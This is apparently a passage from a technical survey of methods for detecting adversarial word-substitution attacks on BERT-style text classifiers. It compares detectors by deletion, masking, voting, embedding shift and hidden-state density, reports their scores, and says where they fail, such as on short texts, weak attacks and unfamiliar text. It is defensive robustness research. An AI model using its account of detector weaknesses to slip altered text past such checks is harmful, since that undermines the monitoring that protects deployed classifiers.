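The detector sorts the scores, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length and passes it to XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Mosca and Rando-Ramirez trained the classifier on 1,500 clean film reviews and 1,500 that PWWS had altered to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The choice of classifier made little difference, since five other kinds came within two points of XGBoost's F1 score of 92.4%.

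Without retraining, the detector had an F1 of 94% on reviews altered by TextFooler, 88% on those altered by BAE, and 93% on news articles altered by PWWS. On film reviews of about 19 words, the F1 fell to 74% even though it still caught 85% of the altered ones, which implies that it wrongly flagged more than a third of the clean reviews. A short text may contain a few ordinary words that matter as much to the prediction as an attacker's substitutes do.

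Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 raises the true positive rate on long reviews from 95% to 98%, and the false positive rate from 10.5% to 17.7%. The paper reports that precision drops by less than two points, but its figures average the precision for adversarial and clean texts. By the usual definition, precision falls from 90% to 85%.

### Masking the words with the largest gradients

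Moon, Joty and Chi (2022), in *GradMask*, use gradients to choose a few words and mask them all at once, which avoids running the model once per word. The detector takes the predicted label $\hat{y}$, computes the gradient of the loss for that label with respect to each word's vector, and ranks the words by the size of this gradient. It replaces the top $K$ words with the mask token, which BERT and similar models know from their pretraining as a blank to fill in. It then runs the model on the masked text $m$ and computes the squared change in confidence,

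$$w = \left(F_{\hat{y}}(x) - F_{\hat{y}}(m)\right)^2.$$

If $w$ exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the text. In the experiments, $K$ was between 1 and 3.

Moon and colleagues also made the comparison that is missing for TextDefense, against a detector that flags every text with low confidence. With RoBERTa as the target model and PWWS as the attack, the results were:

| Texts | AUC, low confidence | AUC, GradMask | False positives at 95% true positives, low confidence | False positives at 95% true positives, GradMask |
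|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 0.922 | 0.954 | 34% | 9% |
| News articles | 0.944 | 0.957 | 25% | 9% |
| Short film reviews | 0.879 | 0.855 | 59% | 39% |

Confidence alone accounts for most of the AUC, and on short reviews it does better than GradMask. Masking helps most when the defender wants to catch nearly every attack. Catching 95% of altered texts by confidence requires a threshold so high that it also flags many clean texts that the model is unsure about. Masking a few words apparently separates these clean texts from altered ones.

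Without squaring the change in confidence, the AUC on long reviews falls from 0.95 to 0.71. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so it can only improve the AUC if some changes are negative, meaning that the model became more confident after the masking. Moon and colleagues' explanation, that squaring makes large changes more distinctive, therefore doesn't account for the gain on its own. Confidence can easily rise in an altered text near the decision boundary. If the masked word still supported the true label, masking it may raise confidence in the wrong label from 0.56 to 0.90. Confidence can't rise that much in a clean text where it is already 0.99. Both rises and falls are therefore signs of attack, which fits the TextDefense results, where attacks widened the range of word scores in both directions.

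Another of their results is harder to explain. When they replaced the gradient ranking with a brute-force search for the single word whose masking changes the confidence most, the AUC on 100 pairs of clean and altered film reviews was 0.62, compared with 0.96 for gradients. On clean news articles, the search produced an average squared change of 0.41, so masking one well-chosen word often reversed a confident prediction. WDR and TextDefense could hardly work if clean texts were this sensitive to masking, yet WDR performs well on the same kind of article. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence against testing every word.

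GradMask detects strong attacks better than weak ones. On news articles with BERT as the target, its AUC was 0.96 against TextFooler, which succeeded on 87% of texts. Its AUC was about 0.75 against two weaker attacks, BAE, which succeeded on 12% of texts, and A2T, a gradient-guided synonym attack, which succeeded on 10%. Moon and colleagues suggest that strong attacks choose crucial words more carefully, so masking those words has a larger effect. The choice of clean texts may also contribute, as it did for TextDefense, because a weak attack succeeds only on texts that were already close to the decision boundary.

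Across target models, however, adversarial text was easier to detect when the model was harder to attack. On long film reviews, the four attacks succeeded on 71% of texts with RoBERTa, where GradMask's average AUC was 0.955, and on 83% with DistilBERT, where it was 0.930. Shen and colleagues found the opposite when they varied the amount of training data. Training the target model on adversarial examples has no consistent effect on detection. For DistilBERT, it raised GradMask's AUC from 0.54 to 0.74 on one set of short reviews and lowered it from 0.81 to 0.34 on another, where it also cut the model's accuracy on clean text from 92% to 83%.

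Masking relies on clean texts keeping their label when they lose a few words. Moon and colleagues tested this on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles in which one or two words determine what a pronoun refers to. Masking had an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.52 for detection by low confidence. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses gradients to choose which words to mask, but then fills in the blanks with a separate language model.

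### Replacing words and comparing labels

In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) argue that an attacker's substitutions work together, so random changes to a text should break their effect. They tested this on 1,000 news articles by replacing 40% of the words with unknown-word tokens. The target model still classified over 90% of the clean articles correctly, and it recovered the right label for half of the adversarial ones. Random synonyms worked better, since they preserve more of the meaning.

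Their detector makes $k = 25$ copies of a text $x$. In each copy it replaces 60% of the words, or 80% in long film reviews, with random synonyms, skipping the most frequent words. It runs the target model on all the copies, adds up the logits for each label, and flags the text if

$$\arg\max_y f_y(x) \neq \arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_y(x_j),$$

that is, if the label chosen by the copies differs from the label of the text itself. The copies' label also serves as a guess at the true one.

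The copies don't have to read well. In one example, TextFooler had altered an article about a browser flaw so that the model labelled it world news with 54% confidence. One of the copies referred to a flaw that "blue users at risk", yet together the copies restored the label "science and technology".

With BERT as the target, the average F1 over five word-substitution attacks was 92% on news articles, 97% on film reviews and 93% on questions from Yahoo Answers. On clean text, replacing the original prediction with the copies' label lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points. The detector needs no training or threshold, but this means a defender can't lower the false positive rate by raising a threshold.

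*VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) replaces words at one position at a time, as *CheckHARD* (Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues) had done. For each word in the input text, it tries the replacements that an existing attack program would consider, drops those that fail the attack's similarity check, and records the target model's label for each remaining version. It flags the text if the majority label for any word differs from the input text's label or ties with another label.

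In one example, an attack changed "test wireless" to "tryout radiocommunication" in a technology article, and the target model labelled the article business. When VoteTRANS replaces "radiocommunication" with "radio" or "wireless", the model labels it technology again. VoteTRANS can use the model's confidence to save time by starting with the most important words, but it doesn't need to, so it also works with a service that returns only labels.

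The main VoteTRANS results use RoBERTa as a "support" model that also votes, so they don't come from the target model alone. Nguyen-Son and colleagues report a few results without RoBERTa, for news articles that PWWS had altered to fool a convolutional network.

| Attack that supplies the substitutes | F1, target model alone | F1, with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 95.2% | 96.5% |
| BAE | 94.4% | 96.7% |
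| DeepWordBug | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Input-Reduction, which deletes words | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| TextFooler | 91.1% | 96.5% |
| PSO, another synonym attack | 88.1% | 96.1% |
| Checklist, which swaps names and numbers | 41.4% | 83.9% |

The target model alone detects adversarial text well with most sources of substitutes. For comparison, WDR's F1 on the same texts was 91.1%. The substitutes don't need to be good synonyms, since deletions and misspellings work better than the synonyms from TextFooler or PSO. A misspelling often turns a word into an unknown one, which is close to deleting it. Checklist fails because it rarely changes the words that the attacker altered.

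Because one word is enough to flag a text, a long text has more chances to trigger a false alarm. On film reviews of about 240 words, checking every word instead of only the most important 10% raised the true positive rate from 97.6% to 98.8%. But the detector also flagged more clean reviews, which lowered the F1 from 96.6% to 95.4%.

### Shifts in the sentence embedding

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), by Tuck and Verma, uses the model's hidden states instead of its output. The detector first computes an embedding $e$ of the text by averaging the last-layer hidden states of all its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then scores each word by the gradient of the loss for the predicted label, adding the sizes of the gradients if the model splits the word into several pieces:

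$$\alpha_k = \sum_{j \in \text{word } k} \left\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \ell \right\rVert_2,$$

where $e_j$ is the input vector of piece $j$.

GPS masks each of the $K$ highest-scoring words separately, whereas GradMask masks its chosen words together. It computes a new embedding $\tilde{e}_k$ for each masked version and measures how far it has turned away from the original:

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e \cdot \tilde{e}_k}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert \tilde{e}_k \rVert}.$$

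This cosine distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. The detector records $s_k$ and $\alpha_k$ for the masked words and zeros for the others, in the order of the text. A BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads a sequence in both directions, classifies this trace as clean or adversarial. It has 257,154 parameters, about 0.2% of RoBERTa's 125 million.

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on all 18 combinations of three datasets (IMDb film reviews, Yelp reviews and AG News articles), three attacks (TextFooler, DeepWordBug and a simplified BERT-ATTACK) and two target models (RoBERTa and DeBERTa). For each combination, they generated 5,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing, half of them adversarial, and set $K$ to 20.

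On average, masking a word shifted the embedding 1.89 times as far in adversarial texts as in clean ones, with typical distances of 0.028 and 0.014. The ratio was 1.93 for words chosen by gradient and 1.88 for words chosen at random, so the whole adversarial text is less stable, including the words the attacker left alone. Similarly, a random pair of words was nearly enough for TextDefense. In about one experiment in nine, adversarial texts did not have larger shifts than clean ones.

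Averaged over the six combinations of dataset and model, the accuracies against each attack were as follows.

| Detector | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, words chosen by gradient | 83% | 89% | 93% |
| GPS, words chosen by attention | 73% | 79% | 85% |
| GPS, words chosen at random | 71% | 78% | 83% |
| TextShield | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| Loss sharpness | 85% | 87% | 85% |

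Attention weights determine how much each word's hidden state draws on the other words. TextShield detects adversarial text with four LSTMs that read gradient-based scores. Tuck and Verma rebuilt it because no official code was available. The sharpness detector measures how steeply the model's loss rises around a text. GPS had the highest average accuracy against TextFooler and DeepWordBug, but the sharpness detector did better against BERT-ATTACK. The headline figure of over 85% accuracy is GPS's overall average, and GPS exceeded 85% in only one of six cases against BERT-ATTACK.

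Choosing words at random works much worse than ranking them by gradient in this comparison, even though both show almost the same average shift. Tuck and Verma attribute the difference to how well each method finds the altered words. But the BiLSTM also receives different importance scores, which are the gradient sizes under gradient ranking and 1 for every chosen word under random choice. The gradient sizes could themselves reveal an attack, wherever the altered words are. Masking random words while still giving the BiLSTM their gradient sizes would separate the two explanations.

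The same problem affects the evidence that finding the altered words leads to better detection. The correlation of about 0.65 comes from 24 results on BERT-ATTACK, covering all four methods of choosing words. It was 0.52 for TextFooler and −0.10 for DeepWordBug. By dataset, it was 0.90 for news articles but 0.26 for IMDb reviews, where it was not statistically significant.

GPS works even when it masks only a few words. On BERT-ATTACK examples with RoBERTa as the target, masking 5 words gave over 98% of the performance of masking 50, and the F1 score varied by less than 0.015 over that range.

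### Transfer between attacks

To see whether GPS generalises, Tuck and Verma trained its BiLSTM on one attack and tested it on another, using Yelp and IMDb reviews. The table gives the F1 score for each pair.

| Trained on | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-ATTACK | Tested on DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.875 | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.875 | 0.649 | 0.943 |

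A detector trained on TextFooler recognises BERT-ATTACK almost as well as one trained on BERT-ATTACK itself. But a detector trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings gets an F1 of only 0.649 on BERT-ATTACK, which is worse than the 0.667 from flagging every text in a balanced test (precision 0.5, true positive rate 1). In the same test, TextShield scored 0.729 and sharpness 0.839.

Tuck and Verma explain that DeepWordBug is the weakest of the three attacks, and that training on a weak attack prepares a detector poorly for a stronger one. This fits the table, since DeepWordBug's texts are the easiest to detect and the detector trained on them does better on TextFooler than on BERT-ATTACK. A misspelt word breaks into unusual pieces, so a network trained on such words may become tuned to much larger disturbances than a fluent substitute causes.

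GPS transferred better between datasets and between models. Training on Yelp and testing on IMDb gave an F1 of 0.878, and the reverse gave 0.855. Moving from DeBERTa to RoBERTa gave 0.880, and the reverse gave 0.827.

### Ranking words for the wrong label

Like TextDefense, all these detectors face the label-shift problem. They have to use the target model's predicted label, which is wrong after a successful attack, whereas the attacker ranked words for the true label.

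The model labels the invented review "The plot was flat and the acting mediocre" positive with confidence 0.56, although "mediocre", the attacker's substitute, still counts slightly against that label. Suppose that deleting "mediocre" raises the confidence to 0.70, while deleting "acting" lowers it to 0.40. A defender who ranks words by their support for "positive" would then put "acting" at the top and "mediocre" at the bottom. Other substitutes, such as "tough" in the WDR example, support the false label and rank near the top.

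Ranking by the size of the effect, whatever its direction, solves much of the problem. For a model with two labels, changing the label makes no difference at all to a ranking by gradient. If $p$ is the confidence in the predicted label and $z$ is the difference between the two logits, the gradients of the loss for the predicted label and for the other label are

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -(1-p)\,\nabla z \quad \text{and} \quad \nabla(-\log(1-p)) = p\,\nabla z.$$

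When there are only two labels, switching them multiplies every word's gradient by the same factor, so the words stay in the same order, but the order can change with three or more labels. In either case, the defender ranks the words of a different text from the one the attacker started with.

Moon and colleagues ranked words by the gradient, which they state they compute for the predicted label. With RoBERTa as the target, the top five words included 72% of the altered words in film reviews, which have two labels, and 49% in news articles, which have four. The figures for DistilBERT were 48% and 32%. Label shift would produce this pattern, but Tuck and Verma found that altered words were easier to locate in news articles than in film reviews. Neither team ranked the words of the same altered texts for both the true label and the false one, which would show directly how much harder altered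 words are to find with the false label.

A detector can also work without locating many of the altered words. On film reviews classified by DistilBERT, fewer than half of these words were among GradMask's five top-ranked words, yet its AUC was 0.92 to 0.94. VoteTRANS and randomised substitution flag a text when changing its words switches the label, so they benefit from the false label an attack produces.

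The two formulas also support the suggestion that TextDefense's gradient test failed because its entropy formula gives too little weight to large values. The factor $1-p$ is 0.01 for a clean text with a confidence of 0.99, and 0.44 for an altered text with a confidence of 0.56. If nothing else differs, the gradients in the altered text are 44 times as large. GradMask and GPS avoid the problem because they use gradients to rank words and measure the reaction in another way. GPS also passes the gradient sizes to its BiLSTM, but a trained network can learn from examples whether large or small values indicate an attack.

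### What each detector learns from attacks

None of these methods changes the target model, but they differ in how much they need to know about attacks.

| Detector | Reaction it records | How it decides | Use of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | Logit margin without each word | XGBoost | Trains on adversarial examples |
| GradMask | Change in confidence with the top words masked | Threshold | No training, but reports a different $K$ for different attacks |
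| Randomised substitution | Label chosen by 25 random copies | Comparison of labels | No training, but assumes that synonyms can undo the attack |
| VoteTRANS | Majority label for each word's substitutes | Comparison of labels | No training, but borrows substitutes from an attack program |
| GPS | Shift in the embedding with each top word masked | BiLSTM | Trains on adversarial examples |

Of the five methods, only GradMask strictly uses the target model alone. Having to choose $K$ hardly weakens its claim to be attack-agnostic, since the AUC on film reviews altered by PWWS was between 0.953 and 0.955 for every value from 1 to 3. VoteTRANS without a support model and randomised substitution use no second classifier, but they depend on substitute words, and the Checklist result shows the effect of substitutes that miss the altered words.

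Tuck and Verma present GPS as a way to detect attacks without knowing which one the attacker uses. The signal itself fits this description, because the embeddings of adversarial texts are generally less stable under all three attacks. But the trained detector's performance depends on which attack supplied its training data. Its F1 score on BERT-ATTACK is 0.839 when trained on one of the other two attacks and 0.649 when trained on the other. WDR has the same weakness in principle, although its detector trained on PWWS also worked well on TextFooler and, for long reviews, on BAE. Mosca and Rando-Ramirez designed WDR for word-level attacks and did not test it on misspellings.

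Training on several attacks at once might reduce this dependence. Tuck and Verma did so in their tests of transfer between datasets, but the same three attacks appeared in both training and testing. A fairer way to test the attack-agnostic claim would be to train on a mixture of attacks and test on one left out of it.

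## Hidden states that lie far from normal text

Detectors based on deletion or masking run the target model on altered copies of a text. A density detector runs the model once, on the text as received, and flags the text if few clean training texts have hidden states near its own.

### Measuring distance with a Gaussian

The best-known version comes from image recognition. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) took the vector $f(x)$ from a classifier's last hidden layer. They assumed that the vectors for each label $c$ form a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with mean $\mu_c$. All labels share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the clouds spread in each direction. If the assumption holds, Bayes' rule gives confidences of the same mathematical form as the classifier's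 own output. That form doesn't show that the hidden states are Gaussian, since a classifier can work well when they aren't. But labelling images by the nearest cloud was about as accurate as using the classifier itself.

The detector's score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest cloud:

$$d^2(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse matrix divides by the variance in each direction, so a departure counts for more where ordinary inputs hardly vary.

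Suppose that hidden states consist of only two numbers, and that ordinary positive reviews have mean (0, 0), variance 1 in each number and a correlation of 0.8 between them. For a text at $(a, b)$, the formula becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{0.36}.$$

Texts at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same ordinary distance from the mean, but the first has $d^2 = 0.4/0.36 = 1.11$ and the second has $d^2 = 3.6/0.36 = 10$. In a two-dimensional Gaussian, the share of points with a larger squared distance is $e^{-d^2/2}$, which is 57% for the first text and 0.7% for the second. The second text is unusual because its two numbers have opposite signs, whereas in ordinary positive reviews they tend to rise and fall together.

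Lee and colleagues computed this distance at several layers, after shifting the image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest cloud. The clouds need only clean images, but the researchers weighted the layers with a logistic regression trained on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the AUC for a ResNet classifier was between 0.916 and 0.999 on four attacks. When they trained the weights on only the simplest attack, the AUC on another attack, DeepFool, fell from 0.916 to 0.781.

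### Robust density estimation, step by step

Yoo and colleagues wanted to detect adversarial text without needing adversarial examples, so they dropped the trained weights and used only the last hidden layer. In BERT and RoBERTa this layer gives 768 numbers per text, which makes the covariance matrix hard to estimate. In some directions, the hidden states of ordinary texts barely vary, with variances around $10^{-12}$. If the estimated mean is off by only 0.001 in such a direction, the squared error divided by the variance adds $0.001^2/10^{-12}$, or one million, to the squared distance. This noise can easily hide the effect of an attack.

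Robust density estimation (RDE) reduces the number of dimensions and then removes outliers. The detector is fitted and used as follows:

1. Run the target model on 8,000 training texts and collect their hidden states.
2. Apply kernel PCA. Ordinary PCA (principal component analysis) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The kernel version first describes each text by its similarity to the others, $\exp(-\gamma\lVert z - z'\rVert^2)$, so it can capture curved patterns too. RDE keeps 100 components.
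3. For each label, find the Minimum Covariance Determinant, which means searching for a subset of slightly more than half the texts that forms the most compact cloud. Compute the mean and covariance from this subset, so that odd or mislabelled training texts can't distort them.
4. For a new text, take the predicted label $\hat{y}$, reduce the hidden state $z$ to the same 100 components, and compute its log-likelihood,

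$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_{\hat{y}})^\top \Sigma_{\hat{y}}^{-1}(z-\mu_{\hat{y}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma_{\hat{y}} + \text{constant}.$$

The detector flags the text if this value is below a threshold. It uses the cloud of the predicted label, whereas Lee and colleagues used the closest cloud. The difference matters when an attacker has pushed a negative review just across the decision boundary. The review's hidden state may still be close to those of negative reviews, but the detector compares it only with those of positive reviews.

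Yoo and colleagues also tested partial versions. The averages over four attacks on BERT, on long film reviews, show how much each step contributes.

| Version | AUC | True positives at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on all 768 numbers | 0.940 | 83% |
| Gaussian after ordinary PCA | 0.947 | 86% |
| Gaussian after kernel PCA | 0.962 | 93% |
| RDE (kernel PCA and outlier removal) | 0.971 | 94% |

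Most of the improvement comes from the kernel. Removing outliers helps less, and on news articles it lowered the AUC slightly in four of eight cases.

The plain Gaussian is a weaker detector than Lee and colleagues' because it lacks their extra layers and trained weights, and it estimates a separate covariance matrix for each label from fewer examples. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the plain Gaussian's AUC was about 0.67 with BERT but at least 0.95 with RoBERTa, while RDE scored about 0.96 with both. The attacks were the same, so the most likely cause is the unstable covariance matrix.

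### The benchmark and its results

Yoo and colleagues released a benchmark of ready-made adversarial examples so that detectors can be compared on the same texts. It covers four datasets (IMDb and SST-2 film reviews, Yelp reviews and AG News articles), four attacks (TextFooler, its stricter variant, PWWS and BAE) and four target models (BERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network). The benchmark saves a lot of time, since the stricter TextFooler took up to 44 hours for 5,000 film reviews.

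In the main test, the clean texts are a separate random sample from the same dataset, including texts the model misclassifies. This sample is closer to ordinary traffic than the clean texts in the TextDefense tests, which were the originals of successful attacks.

Yoo and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, leaving out the stricter TextFooler on SST-2 because it rarely succeeded there. Of the remaining 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model, RDE had the highest AUC in 29, and FGWS led by 0.001 in the other. The other methods compared were the plain Gaussian and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the language model GPT-2. None of the methods RDE was compared with deletes or masks words, so the result doesn't show that density works better than measuring how the target model's output changes when words are deleted or masked. With BERT as the target model,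 RDE's AUCs were as follows, with the true positive rate at 10% false positives in brackets.

| Texts | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Stricter TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.977 (97%) | 0.952 (88%) | 0.969 (94%) | 0.987 (99%) |
| News articles | 0.969 (96%) | 0.954 (89%) | 0.969 (97%) | 0.975 (98%) |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.964 (98%) | 0.949 (93%) | 0.962 (97%) | 0.964 (100%) |
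| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.877 (66%) | 0.866 (54%) | 0.810 (48%) | not tested |

On the three datasets with longer texts, RDE detects the weaker attacks (BAE and the stricter TextFooler) about as well as the other attacks, whereas TextDefense and GradMask both did worse on weak attacks. Part of the difference may arise because this benchmark's clean texts are a separate sample and so aren't unusually close to the decision boundary.

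RDE struggles with short film reviews (median 16 words) as much as WDR and GradMask do. It misses about half of the short reviews that BAE altered. When PWWS altered the reviews to attack BERT, FGWS caught 80% of them and RDE caught 54% at the same false positive rate, although their AUCs were almost equal.

RDE also works on misspellings, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93 on film reviews and news articles. But when Yoo and colleagues added failed attacks to the adversarial texts, its AUC fell sharply for BAE and the stricter TextFooler. Some failed attacks are nearly identical to the original text, so missing them isn't a serious error.

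### Other ways to describe the normal region

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) replaces the Gaussian model of ordinary texts with halfspace-mass depth. This method splits the space in two at random many times and averages the share of training texts that fall on the same side as the new text. A text at the edge of the data gets a low score. The detector, LAROUSSE, assumes nothing about the shape of the data, and its score has no gradient for an attacker to follow. The paper also adds more attacks to Yoo and colleagues' benchmark.

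Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) examines the distances from a text to its nearest neighbours. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) proposed it for detecting adversarial images, and Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, adapted it to BERT. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $k$ neighbours, the estimate is

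$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

LID is high when a text's closest neighbours are almost as far away as its other neighbours. It is 1.7 for neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and about 23 for distances of 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1. Doubling every distance leaves LID unchanged, so it doesn't measure density. Liu and colleagues computed it at each of BERT's 12 layers and trained a logistic regression on the 12 values from clean and adversarial texts.

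Their second detector, the MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method (MDRE), measures the distance from a text to the nearest training text with the same predicted label. It does this with four models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART) and again trains a logistic regression on the distances. They tested both detectors on IMDb film reviews and on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are related. The table gives the accuracies on balanced test sets, where guessing would score 50%.

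| Texts | Attack | LID | MDRE | MDRE with BERT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Misspellings | 91% | 92% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Synonyms | 84% | 76% | 75% |
| Film reviews | Translation into another language and back | 91% | 95% | 91% |
| Sentence pairs | Misspellings | 73% | 70% | 61% |
| Sentence pairs | Synonyms | 58% | 63% | 59% |
| Sentence pairs | Translation into another language and back | 61% | 68% | 64% |

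The three extra models add little on film reviews but more on sentence pairs. The translated reviews are a rare test against a sentence-level attack. But RoBERTa, XLNet and BART correctly labelled only 30 to 33% of them, compared with 79 to 87% of the reviews altered with synonyms, so translation may have changed the sentiment of many reviews. The clean reviews also hadn't been translated, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise translated text.

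Results on images also suggest caution about LID. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) trained a LID detector on the same attack and settings they used to test it. On CIFAR-10, it caught 89% of the images from one attack at the attack's lowest confidence setting, but only 43% at a higher setting. It caught between 1% and 18% of adversarial images made against a different network. Liu and colleagues didn't run either test on text.

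### Why image detectors may not suit text

In *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, Raina and Gales (2022) argue that methods built for images transfer poorly to text, because an attacker has to replace whole words rather than make tiny changes. In their view, the target classifier relies on a few main directions in the space of hidden states, and an attack has to move the text's hidden state along these. Replacing a word also leaves a "residue" in directions that the classifier hardly uses. Their detector, a linear classifier with 769 parameters, learns from adversarial examples to recognise this residue in BERT's final hidden state.

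The residue detector had the highest F1 on four of five tasks. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.75 for the model's uncertainty. Flagging every text would score 0.67. On DBpedia, which sorts texts into 14 topics, the model's uncertainty did better than the residue detector, with an F1 of 0.90 compared with 0.80.

When Raina and Gales then altered a Twitter classifier's input vectors by small continuous amounts, the Mahalanobis distance did better than the residue detector. The residue detector did better when they reduced images to four brightness levels and replaced individual pixel values. The step size of the changes therefore seems to matter more than whether the input is text or an image.

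But their low scores for the Mahalanobis distance are partly due to the test. Their attack replaces a fixed number of words, 25 in a film review, so it can push a text well past the decision boundary. The attack also fooled the film review classifier only 70% of the time, and the test appears to include the failed attempts. On successful PWWS attacks that stopped at the boundary, the plain Gaussian of Yoo and colleagues had an F1 of 0.82, and RDE raised this to 0.89. Image methods can therefore work on text if the covariance is estimated carefully.

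The residue detector transferred well in one test. After training on word replacements, it had an F1 of 0.81 on an attack that adds three words to the end of a message, compared with 0.84 on replacements. Like LID, it uses only the target model's hidden states, but it isn't strictly a target-model-only method because it is trained on attacks.

### A second network that learns the density

Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CASN*, argue that density estimates fail when adversarial texts lie close to normal ones. They add random noise to the hidden states of clean texts and train a class-aware score network to find the direction back to normal text. To test a new text, the detector moves the text's hidden states in that direction in many small steps and measures how far they end up from where they started, which should be further for adversarial texts.

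The score network is built on XLNet, a language model comparable in size to BERT, so this detector doesn't use the target model alone. It is still attack-agnostic, since its training uses no adversarial examples. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is very slow and that a network trained on one kind of text is unlikely to work well on others.

Its AUC with BERT was above 0.99 in eight of twelve combinations of dataset and attack. On news articles altered by the stricter TextFooler, it was 0.958, compared with 0.670 for RDE. Yoo and colleagues report a higher AUC for RDE on the same kind of text, 0.975, because they counted only successful attacks, while Bao and colleagues also counted failed ones.

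The near-perfect scores are surprising for that reason. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, BAE succeeded on only 14% of the news articles it attacked. Most of its output in such a test should therefore be failed attempts, yet the score network's AUC on them was 0.999. The network may be recognising odd wording or a difference in how the attack program formats text. Running clean texts through the program without changing any words would show which. In one experiment on news articles, removing the part of the training that separates the labels lowered the AUC to 0.227, which means that adversarial texts usually drifted less than clean ones. The larger drift of adversarial texts therefore depends at least partly on how the network is trained.

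### An attack or just an unusual text?

All these detectors rely on the assumption that adversarial texts lie outside the region of normal text. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* starts from the same assumption. Even if this assumption is true, harmless texts can also lie outside that region. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats adversarial changes as a subtle case of distribution shift, where inputs differ from the training data.

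This confusion is easy to measure on images. Lee and colleagues designed their score to flag both attacks and ordinary images of unfamiliar kinds, which they present as an advantage. In one test, they tuned the detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier using only normal and adversarial images, with a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. The detector then flagged 76% of photographs of house numbers and 96 to 98% of images from two other collections, even though none of these images had been attacked. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) also reports that a Mahalanobis detector flags both heavily altered images and unfamiliar ones, though it catches the altered ones more reliably.

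The same distance can also flag harmless but unfamiliar text. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Podolskiy and colleagues used it to recognise requests outside the categories an assistant was trained to handle, and achieved state-of-the-art results. A detector based on this distance would then flag a customer who asks about something new, just as it would flag an attacker. Liu and colleagues warn that clean texts from a different distribution affect both of their detectors. Their sentence-pair test used clean texts from sources absent from the training data, and accuracy was much lower than on film reviews. The sentence pairs were also much shorter and had three labels instead of two, so the unfamiliar sources may not be the only cause.

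RDE's results provide little evidence about this risk because its clean test texts come from the same datasets as its training texts. A false positive rate of 10% on film reviews may not hold for text about other subjects.

However, not every unusual text should cause a false alarm, because the last hidden layer mostly keeps what the classifier needs to choose a label. A clearly positive review of an unfamiliar product, for example, may land among ordinary positive reviews. Lee and colleagues found that unfamiliar images were often easier to detect from earlier layers than from the last one. RDE uses only the last layer, so it may miss unusual wording. It may also flag an ordinary review with mixed opinions, because such a review lies between the labels.

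Density may partly measure low confidence. RDE's AUC falls when failed attacks are included, which suggests that its signal depends largely on how close a text is to the decision boundary. But density must add some information of its own, because RDE still works, with a loss of three to six points of AUC, when an attacker continues until the model is 90% confident.

Researchers still use the Mahalanobis distance as a general test for anomalies. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) applies it to the hidden states of pretrained models, including to detect adversarial images. The distance measures where a hidden state lies, and the embedding shifts that Tuck and Verma measure could complement it by showing how stable that state is. A simple first test of RDE would be to fit it to film reviews and run it on unaltered restaurant reviews, both of which are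 in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. The share of restaurant reviews flagged would show how often a change of subject causes a false alarm.

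## Loss sharpness and universal perturbations

BERT and similar models convert each word into a vector, called its input embedding, before processing a text. Two detectors from 2023 make small changes to these vectors and check how the target model responds. The changed vectors usually don't match real words, but this doesn't matter because only the model processes them. The defender also doesn't have to choose which words to delete, mask or replace. Both detectors need white-box access.

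### Searching for the worst small change

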